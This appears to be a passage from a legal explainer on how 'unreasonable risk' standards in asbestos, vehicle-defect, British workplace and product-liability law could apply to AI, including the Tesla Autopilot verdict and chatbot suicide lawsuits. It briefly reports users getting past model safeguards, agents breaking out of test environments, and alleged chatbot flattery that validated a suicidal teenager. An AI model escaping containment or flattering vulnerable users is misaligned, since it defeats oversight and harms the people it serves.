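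The EPA had also counted only the lives it would save by 2000 and treated later ones as "unquantified benefits", which it used to justify the highest costs. The court held that such benefits can decide a close case but cannot justify a rule whose measured costs far exceed its measured benefits. This would be a problem for an AI agency, because nearly all the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is hard to quantify. The agency could fairly reply that the EPA had left out numbers it could easily have calculated, and that the court accepted that some benefits remain impossible to quantify after an agency's best attempt.

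The ban survived only for products that companies had already stopped making or importing when the EPA issued it. Rothschild (2024) recounts that after the decision the agency did not try again to use its power under the Act against a chemical already on the market. Officials, environmental groups and members of Congress spent decades arguing about why the ban had failed and whether to amend the Act.

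### Taking cost out of the question

Congress amended the Act in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, the EPA must restrict the chemical enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. The agency must still consider economic effects when it chooses among restrictions, and it can exempt some critical uses that have no feasible safer alternative. Congress also deleted the words "least burdensome" from the Act.

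The amendment separates how large a risk is from how much it would cost to reduce, which negligence law considers together. In a negligence case, a risk can be unreasonable because it would have been cheap to reduce. The EPA now needs another way to decide how much danger is too much. For cancer, it has used benchmarks such as one extra case per 10,000 exposed workers, which it treats as guides rather than fixed limits. The Act doesn't require zero risk, so calling a risk "unreasonable" still requires a judgment about how much danger people should have to accept.

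In 2024, 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos, the EPA used the amended Act to ban chrysotile, the only form that companies were still known to import. The agency must still support its rules with substantial evidence in court, as it had to in 1991.

### Truck wheels and steering arms

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires manufacturers to tell owners about safety-related defects and, since 1974, to repair them for free. It defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" and against unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents happen. The chairman of the Senate committee explained that his colleagues had added the word "unreasonable" hoping there would be "some commonsense applied to this".

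General Motors (GM) fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years with a three-piece wheel that sometimes broke apart without warning. When the government ordered GM to notify the owners, it refused, blaming owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with camper bodies. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures. A statistician projected that it could have documented 1,503 failures by contacting everyone known to have had one. Even the larger figure was about 0.2% of the 810,000 wheels GM had fitted.

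In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), nobody disputed that a collapsing wheel posed an unreasonable risk, but the parties disagreed about what counts as a defect. The court applied the same "commonsense" balance of safety against cost. Manufacturers do not have to make parts that never fail, since tyres and brakes wear out. But parts are defective if a significant number of them fail in normal operation, which includes misuse that a manufacturer should expect. GM's own lawyer had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion".

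The court then divided the burden of proof. The government has to show a significant number of failures that age and wear do not explain. This number need not be a large share of the parts sold, and what counts as significant depends partly on how important the part is to safety. The court then presumes that the failures happened in ordinary use unless the manufacturer proves that gross and unforeseeable abuse caused them. Some owners' statements described very heavy loads, including one that brought a truck's total weight to 9,700 pounds, so the court sent the case back for a trial on GM's defence.

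AI developers face a similar problem with users who persuade a model to bypass its safeguards. Under the reasoning in the wheels case, a developer that knows people try this every day could not dismiss it as abuse. The developer might be able to dismiss an attack that took a team of experts several months.

Carmakers also argued that the government should always have to show some minimum number of past and future accidents, according to an agency memo on the Center for Auto Safety's website. The D.C. Circuit did not require this in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), a case about a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs that could snap and leave the driver unable to steer. GM had sold six times as many replacements of the part for those models as for the models before and after. GM's expert calculated that the roughly 40,000 affected cars still on the road had a less than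 1% chance of causing even one death. The court still ruled for the government, because undisputed failures that made drivers lose control of their cars were enough to demonstrate an unreasonable risk. Ten years later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stated that any defect involving loss of control presumptively presents such a risk.

The danger from the slides was also remote, but the agency lost that case. The Fifth Circuit distinguished the Cadillac case because the remedy there was expected to eliminate the danger entirely, which nobody could expect of a warning sign. An agency is therefore in a much stronger position to act on a very small probability of harm if it has a fix that works.

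It also helps the government to have broken parts to show a judge. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government lost in the D.C. Circuit after claiming that the brakes on some GM cars locked and made them skid. It had to rely on circumstantial evidence, which the court called a "starkly different situation" from the earlier cases, whose records had "abounded with broken wheels and failed pitman arms" (the steering parts).

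### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

British workplace law uses a different phrase and is stricter with companies. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The main interpretation of those words comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal ruled against the Board after the side of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner.

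Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may omit the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. Bampton (2025) also quotes his requirement that the owner make this computation before the accident. This guards against hindsight and makes it harder for a company to defend itself with a calculation its lawyers produced for the trial.

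In the notation used earlier for the marginal Hand formula, a precaution is required if

B < d × (P₀ − P₁) × L

where d is a disproportion factor greater than 1. In the American version, d is exactly 1.

The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has no fixed method for choosing d. But according to HSE guidance, its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. One precaution in the first section's example cost $45,000 and reduced the expected loss by $40,000, so an American company could reasonably leave it out. If d is 2, a British employer would have to take that precaution, because it cost less than $80,000, twice the reduction in expected loss.

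Several of the HSE's other principles would matter to AI developers. The HSE does not accept a company's inability to afford a safeguard as a reason to omit it, so a start-up and a large company face the same test. It gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people, because society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. It also warns companies that a practice may be inadequate even if everyone in their industry follows it.

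HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new inspectors, adds that they should not enforce a stricter practice merely because a few employers have adopted it. If a technology is too new to have established good practice, the company should follow whatever existing practice applies and then consider what more it could do. The presumption is that it will take any further measure that reduces the risk, unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate.

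These factors are the regulator's reading of the law, and it admits in its guidance that the courts have said little. SHP, a trade magazine for safety professionals, notes that *Edwards* was a civil claim for personal injury, decided 25 years before the Act under which employers now face prosecution.

### Who has to prove it in Britain

Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer accused of breaking this duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Insurance Day reports a ruling that prosecutors need to prove only that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury, without identifying the particular precautions the employer should have taken.

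Criminal defendants rarely bear such a burden, and in 1975 an MP asked the government to reverse it. The minister refused, reasoning that defendants will already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). The same could be said of an AI developer, which knows far more than any prosecutor about what it tested and which safeguards it rejected.

Approved codes of practice make the burden more manageable. The HSE can approve a code that describes how to comply with a legal duty. Under section 17 of the Act, ignoring a code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors show that an employer failed to follow a relevant provision, the court must treat the breach of the duty as proved unless it is satisfied that the employer complied in some other way. A company can therefore try something better than the code, but it has to justify doing so. These codes have considerably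 more force than Britain's data protection codes, which a court need only take into account.

### Choices for an AI statute

A legislature that wants to ban unreasonable risk from AI could copy any of these approaches, and its choice would affect the outcome of cases more than the wording of the ban would.

| Law | Does cost count? | Who has to prove what | How courts decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products (1972 Act) | Yes, in deciding whether a risk is unreasonable | The agency proves that the rule is reasonably necessary | Review for substantial evidence |
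| Chemicals, 1976–2016 | Yes, and the agency must use the least burdensome adequate measure | The agency proves that milder measures would fail | Review for substantial evidence |
| Chemicals since 2016 | Only in choosing restrictions | The agency proves that the risk is unreasonable | Review for substantial evidence |
| Vehicle defects | Yes, in a "commonsense" balance | The government proves significant failures; the manufacturer proves gross abuse | A fresh trial |
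| British workplaces | Only if grossly disproportionate to the risk | The prosecution proves a risk; the employer proves that it could not reasonably do more | A criminal trial |

If the legislature doesn't mention cost, courts will probably still consider it, because federal judges have read "unreasonable risk" in several statutes to require weighing risks against costs, as in tort law. If an agency wants to keep a model off the market, the benefits people would lose count against doing so. A judge who followed *Corrosion Proof Fittings* would also ask what people would use instead. The agency could lose in court if it hadn't considered that they might switch to another developer's model with weaker safeguards.

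Leaving cost out, as Congress did in 2016, would spare the agency from putting a price on a catastrophe. But the agency would then need a threshold for acceptable danger, and AI has no equivalent of the EPA's cancer benchmarks. The British test is an attractive compromise because it lets a developer reject safeguards whose cost far exceeds their benefit, but not those whose cost exceeds it only slightly. It still depends on an estimate of the risk, and if estimates differ a thousandfold, requiring cost to exceed benefit by a factor of 3 or 10 will rarely settle whether a safeguard is needed.

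The burden of proof is likely to matter more than the treatment of cost. Whoever carries it loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as evidence about a new model usually will be. If the agency has to prove that a risk is unreasonable, as the EPA did, models of doubtful safety will go on sale. If the developer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, as in Britain, it will have to add safeguards or wait. The US Senate has discussed a move toward the British approach, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable steps. The main objection to putting the burden on developers is that they can hardly prove that no further safeguard was worth having when experts disagree about which safeguards work. A code like those in Britain would at least give developers a definite standard to meet.

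The legislature also has to decide how closely judges may check the agency's work. In the slide and asbestos cases, Congress had required substantial evidence so that courts would review the agency's decision more strictly than under the usual test of whether it acted arbitrarily. The Fifth Circuit acknowledged that it was rational to assume that people would heed a warning sign, but said that "mere rationality is not enough". Under the more lenient test, the court might well have upheld the CPSC's requirement for warning signs. A legislature that expects an AI agency to act on incomplete evidence should choose that test or specify what evidence is enough, such as a model's results on a named test of dangerous capabilities.

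### When there are no injuries to count

The agencies in these cases had evidence of past harm, and they still often lost. The CPSC had 11 paralysed swimmers, the EPA had decades of research on people who had breathed asbestos, and the vehicle regulators had hundreds of broken wheels. For catastrophic AI risks, a regulator will have laboratory tests, expert forecasts and a few near misses.

Courts have been wary of such evidence. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) summarises a decision that struck down a ban on a type of foam insulation. The court held that the CPSC, which had relied partly on measurements of formaldehyde in homes and laboratories, lacked substantial evidence. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon have a similar weakness, because researchers have to use harmless stand-ins and then estimate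 what would happen with the dangerous material.

The vehicle cases suggest a way round this by counting failures instead of injuries. An AI regulator could record how often users get past a model's safeguards, or how often agents break out of test environments, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Judge Leventhal, who wrote the wheels decision and partly dissented in the Cadillac case, thought that proof of a systematic steering defect early in a car's life would justify an order "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". He could assume that a driver who cannot steer is in danger, but a model that answers a forbidden question about pathogens endangers people only if the user means harm, has the skill and materials to act on the answer, and could not have found it elsewhere. Experts disagree about how often all three conditions would be met.

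Agencies also have less time to act on AI. The EPA spent ten years on its asbestos rule, and most AI models would have been replaced several times in that period. That favours the British arrangement, in which the company must do its computation before anything goes wrong and have it ready for an inspector. The older American methods may work well enough for more common harms, because more than a billion people use AI, and products used that widely produce complaints and injuries that an agency can count.

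## How has the standard been applied to automated cars and chatbots?

People hurt in crashes involving driver-assistance software have sued carmakers, and families whose relatives died after long conversations with chatbots have sued AI developers. Most of these plaintiffs rely on product liability, alongside negligence or instead of it, and that choice changes what a jury has to judge.

### Conduct or product

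Negligence depends on a company's conduct, but product liability depends on the product it sold, so even a careful company can be liable if a defect injures someone. Lawyers therefore call this liability "strict". Strict liability is easy to apply to a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle, because a court can compare the bottle with the maker's own specification. A design defect is in the specification itself, so every item has it, and courts need another way to decide when a design is too dangerous.

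Many American courts start with the consumer-expectation test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Courts also use a risk-utility test, which weighs the design's dangers against its benefits.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff could win under either test. Ray Barker, standing in for the regular operator, was using a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a building site. When the loader seemed about to tip, he scrambled out and falling timber hit him. He argued that it should have had seat belts, a roll bar and outriggers (arms that steady a vehicle). The trial judge told jurors to decide whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for the manufacturer. The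 Supreme Court overturned the verdict.

Under *Barker*'s risk-utility test, the plaintiff has to prove only that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had for users. The court shifted the burden of proof because manufacturers know far more about these technical matters than injured people do. The British minister who defended the burden on employers in 1975 had a similar reason.

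The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability left the burden of proof with the plaintiff, who generally has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk and show that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Some states follow this approach, while others, including Florida, still let plaintiffs rely on consumer expectations.

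The risk-utility test often raises the same question as negligence. Suppose a carmaker could add a camera that checks where drivers are looking. It costs $100 a car and cuts the chance of a death over the car's life by one in 50,000. At $9.1 million a life, the US Department of Transportation's figure from 2015, the expected saving is $182 a car. Because the saving exceeds the cost, leaving the camera out is careless under the Hand formula and makes the car defective under the risk-utility test.

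The type of claim matters more when there is little evidence. If jurors cannot tell whether the camera was worth having, the carmaker loses under *Barker*, but the plaintiff loses in negligence or under the Restatement. The type of claim also matters when nobody knew of the danger in time. *Barker* allowed jurors to use hindsight to find a design too dangerous, which negligence law forbids. A Florida statute, however, requires courts to judge a design by what was known when the product was made. The consumer-expectation test differs most from negligence because a company's own advertising can raise consumers' expectations.

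### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer within a lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, but it needed an attentive driver. It limited the car to 45 mph on that road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

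The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the evidence against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let them switch it on anywhere. In three months, McGee, the driver, had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, put the car in park and started Autopilot again.

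Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the last two claims before trial (Stempel, 2025). The design and warning claims were both in strict liability, so the jury could hold Tesla liable without finding that it had been careless.

Tesla argued that its car met the industry standards of 2019, under which the driver alone decided when and where to use driver-assistance features. The plaintiffs replied that General Motors already prevented drivers from using its rival system, Super Cruise, on unsuitable roads. Federal crash investigators had also recommended in 2017 that Tesla and other carmakers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for. The two sides were disputing whether following industry custom is enough, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, even though nobody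 had claimed negligence.

Tesla also said it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger, because every driver knows to watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant question was instead whether drivers would find it obvious that they could not rely on Autopilot to prevent a collision. McGee had testified that he knew he was responsible for the car but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Tesla's own surveys showed that many consumers took the name to mean the car could drive itself. Bloom left the question to the jury.

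Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. But Florida law requires only that a defect be a substantial factor in the injury, and a driver's foreseeable carelessness does not relieve the manufacturer of liability. The experts said that Autopilot had made drivers like McGee complacent, and Bloom held that a jury could believe them.

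In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned the rest to McGee, who had already settled. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. But in *Benavides* the victim was, for the first time, a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. A bystander injured beside the road is much harder to blame than a driver.

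Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled by early December. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensation. If it were based on the full $129 million, including McGee's share, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

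In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups dispute the finding of liability itself. They say the case is about three missing technologies: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They argue that none was customary in 2019 and that ordinary consumers expected none of them. They also argue that braking for hazards outside the lane might make a car stop for hazards that aren't there and cause a crash behind it. If adding one safety feature exposes a company to claims that it should have added three more, they say, companies will add fewer.

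The argument is strong for the braking system but weak for the block on unsuitable roads. Tesla says the plaintiffs' experts could not name any car that would have stopped, but a competitor had already built such a block, and Tesla could presumably have added one through software. The argument also does not account for how Autopilot may have created part of the danger by encouraging drivers to look away. A developer that sells an AI agent as able to work unsupervised, while telling customers in its terms to check everything, should expect the same criticism.

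### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a benchmark before any crash occurs. It covers vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone monitoring them, so Autopilot as McGee used it would not qualify. The government must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

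"Careful and competent" comes from British criminal law, under which a court judges one driver's behaviour on one occasion. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to a "level of safety", which makes more sense as a rate over many journeys. The standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or distracted by their phones.

Suppose human drivers cause ten serious crashes per 100 million miles, and careful and competent ones would cause six. An automated fleet that causes eight would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but would not be as safe as careful and competent ones. The Act's two aims therefore conflict, and a regulator that insisted on both would keep the fleet off the road even though it would prevent crashes. A fleet that causes five would meet both aims. But one of those five might be a crash that any learner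 would have avoided, such as driving into a lorry that the software mistook for sky. The fleet's overall record would not be a defence to a negligence claim about that crash.

Measuring the rate is also difficult. Nobody records how many miles careful and competent people drive, so officials would have to estimate their crash rate, perhaps by excluding crashes that involved alcohol, speeding or fatigue. Deaths are too rare to provide a quick answer. If careful drivers caused one death every 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was no worse. Regulators will have to rely on lesser crashes, near misses and simulations. They also need to compare crash rates under similar driving conditions. Before the Key Largo crash, Tesla had published reports suggesting that its cars were far safer on Autopilot,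 but such figures overstate the benefit of a system that people use mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

Britain can use a fleet-wide benchmark more easily than an American jury can, because it compensates victims separately. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A victim doesn't have to prove that the software drove worse than a careful person. The jury in *Benavides* had to decide compensation and judge the design in the same case, which concerned only one crash.

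### The chatbot cases

Whether to judge a single case or the whole record also matters for chatbots. OpenAI says that ChatGPT conversations involving signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are "extremely rare". But people suing the company cite its August 2025 figure of more than 700 million weekly users. If one in 10,000 users had such a conversation each week, that would be more than 70,000 people.

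The first of these cases to produce an important ruling was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after using Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. In October 2024 she sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

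In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She also kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology essential to the app. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that this could make Google liable as the manufacturer of a component. A developer that supplies its model to other companies could face the same argument. No court decided whether the app was defective. Calvert's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* reported in February 2026 that a settlement was likely.

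In *Raine v. OpenAI*, now the better-known case, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after their 16-year-old son's suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and validated his most destructive thoughts. Their claims are for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, the Daily Journal reported. The strict liability claim relies on consumer expectations, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

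On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI from around California. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused all 12 cases until a judge could be assigned to manage them together. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, expected suits it filed in October to join the group, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported on the proceedings on 1 December. None of the cases appears to have a verdict or a public trial date yet.

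In a memorandum asking the court to group the cases, several plaintiffs listed the features of ChatGPT they consider defective: it remembers intimate details between conversations, imitates human empathy, flatters users and reflects their emotions back at them, encourages them to keep talking, and is available all day and night. They also say OpenAI released it "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". That last complaint is about the company's conduct, so it belongs as much to negligence as to product liability.

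If a California jury hears these cases, the outcome could depend on which test for a design defect applies. The state's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that jurors may use the consumer-expectation test only where they can judge from everyday experience how safe a product should be. The plaintiffs can argue that anyone knows a chatbot should not encourage a suicidal teenager. OpenAI can reply that jurors need experts to understand how a language model behaves over thousands of messages. If OpenAI wins that argument, the plaintiffs can turn to *Barker*'s risk-utility test, and the company will have to prove that features such as memory and warmth do more good than harm.

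OpenAI could argue that many users value those features, and that a chatbot that ended every conversation at the first sign of distress might leave some people with nobody to talk to. The plaintiffs' best answer would be to propose a narrower change, such as keeping the chatbot's warmth but transferring users in danger to a person. Jurors would then need evidence about how often the system recognises danger correctly.

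### Is a chatbot a product?

Companies argue that a chatbot is a service that delivers speech, so product liability does not apply. They have some support from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that faulty software might be a product too.

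A chatbot resembles both the book and the chart. Plaintiffs stress that a company designs it, could have given it different features, and sells the same system to millions of people. Conway partly agreed, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from the ideas it expressed.

In *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, the judge could make a similar division because infinite scrolling works the same way whatever the posts contain. The division is harder to make with a chatbot, because its flattery results from how the developer trained the model but reaches the user only as words. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that the plaintiff should identify an engineering choice, such as the lack of a mechanism that makes the model refuse. That is probably the best way to keep the claim about the product rather than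 its words, although jurors would still have to read the conversations to know whether the mechanism failed.

Plaintiffs who lose this argument can still sue for negligence. They would then have to prove that the developer was careless, and in California they would give up *Barker*'s shift in the burden of proof.

### Is its output protected speech?

A free speech defence would be more damaging, because it could defeat negligence claims as well. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, prevents people from suing over allegedly harmful speech. Calvert agrees that it protects chatbot output. He thinks most injury claims would then fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's very demanding test for incitement to violence. Users also have a right to receive information. A developer that feared a lawsuit over every upsetting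 answer might make its model refuse to discuss suicide, war or illness.

On the other side, Tech Justice Law argues that a chatbot's output lacks the human intention that expression requires. Conway said only that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage. The defence remains open, so headlines saying that a chatbot is not speech overstated her ruling.

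Chatbot output has some claim to protection as speech, because a developer makes many expressive choices when it trains a model and people use the results to learn and to argue. But courts have long allowed some liability for words that do more than express an idea, such as fraud or negligent professional advice. A court could therefore protect opinions about death in a chatbot's output while letting a jury decide whether the system should have detected that a particular child was in danger.

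Section 230 shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, but it protects OpenAI less because ChatGPT writes its own answers. Stanford Law School's article adds that OpenAI's system cards describe in detail how the company shapes those answers, which would make it awkward for OpenAI to claim that it only passes information along.

### What caused the harm?

OpenAI disputes what caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, the company points to problems he had before he used ChatGPT and says that the system directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted. Calvert notes that many factors influence a suicide, so each case needs its own inquiry. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though with exceptions.

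The plaintiffs don't have to show that the chatbot was the only cause. California uses a substantial-factor test, as Florida did in *Benavides*, where the driver was mostly to blame and Tesla still had to pay. Tech Justice Law says Mathias Habib had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death, which also favours the plaintiffs. The 100 referrals could help either side. They are evidence that a safeguard worked, but a jury might conclude that a system that had detected the danger 100 times should have done more than repeat the same advice.

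Foreseeability is harder to judge when a user harms someone else. Relatives of victims of the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI in Florida, saying ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the shooting may depend on what the gunman typed. A company with automated threat detection can hardly argue that threats in general are unforeseeable, but it can argue that a particular conversation looked like thousands of harmless ones.

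### The state suits

Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain, the states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The complaints cite a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety, which they say it did not keep, and the age ratings it gave its app. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. (California's suit over the Hugging Face attack followed in November.)

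To win a deception claim, a state has to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death or which safeguards would have been enough, which are some of the hardest questions in the private cases. The same statements could help the families, because parents who read that a product is suitable for 13-year-olds will expect it to be safe for them. But a company could avoid a deception claim by promising less, which would not make its chatbot safer.

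### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive settles one of these disputes by expressly treating software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, information is not a product, so a company might still argue that a chatbot's answer is information and only the system behind it is a product. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring them under the new rules.

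A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectation test, except that a court decides what the public is entitled to expect, regardless of what people actually expect. The court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to keep learning after release. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health, which matters for claims like those against OpenAI.

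The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume one if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could therefore matter in private lawsuits. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

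A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit this defence. The defence may be narrower than it sounds for AI developers, because it depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company knew. Published research on a model's weaknesses could therefore defeat it. A company also remains responsible for defects that arise because it failed to supply a safety update within its control.

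In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Courts would also have presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care had influenced an AI system's output if the claimant proved the breach and the influence was reasonably likely. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

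Fault-based claims therefore remain under the differing laws of the 27 member states. They matter most for losses that the Product Liability Directive does not cover. The directive compensates only individuals, so if an AI agent damaged a business's systems, the business would generally have to rely on a contract or prove negligence under national law. A job applicant who lost income because a biased system rejected her would generally have to do the same, unless discrimination law gave her an easier claim.

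## Can a law say in advance what will count as reasonable?

The EU's new product liability rules use presumptions to help injured people, but American legislators have also used them to help companies. They do this by keeping the word "reasonable" in a statute and listing steps a company can take beforehand to gain some legal protection.

### From evidence to immunity

The weakest protection a law can give a company is to treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. The company can tell the jury that it took the listed steps, but the jury can still find it careless. The four considerations in California's SB 1047 would have worked this way.

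A rebuttable presumption is stronger. Once the company proves that it took the listed steps, the court must conclude that it used reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves that it did not. An affirmative defence goes further, because a company that proves one wins even if everything the plaintiff says is true. Jurors who think the listed steps were inadequate cannot hold the company liable for that reason.

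Under a full safe harbour, the law bars the claim or treats the company as having complied, so a judge can often end the case before trial. From 1996, for instance, Michigan barred most lawsuits over the safety of drugs that the federal regulator had approved. Its legislature repealed that protection in 2023.

| Protection | Effect if the company took the listed steps | How the company can still lose | Example |
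|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The jury may count it in the company's favour | The jury thinks more was necessary | SB 1047's four considerations |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from the conclusion that the company was careful | The other side proves that it was careless | Colorado's 2024 AI Act |
| Affirmative defence | The company wins | It cannot prove that it took the steps | Ohio's data security law |
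| Full safe harbour | There is no claim to answer | The case falls within an exception | Michigan's former drug law |

### Breaking a statute and obeying one

Without such a provision, breaking a safety statute usually hurts a company in court more than obeying one helps it. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without lights died in a collision with a car. A New York statute required lights, but the trial judge let the jury decide whether driving without them had been careless. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the state's highest court, held that an unexcused violation "is negligence in itself". Under this rule, which lawyers call negligence per se, the jury no longer decides what a reasonable person would have done, because the legislature has already decided it.

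Section 14 of the third Restatement limits the rule to statutes designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. An English court applied the same limit in *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). A shipowner had ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the plaintiff lost because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading. The Restatement also accepts some excuses, such as a reasonable attempt to comply.

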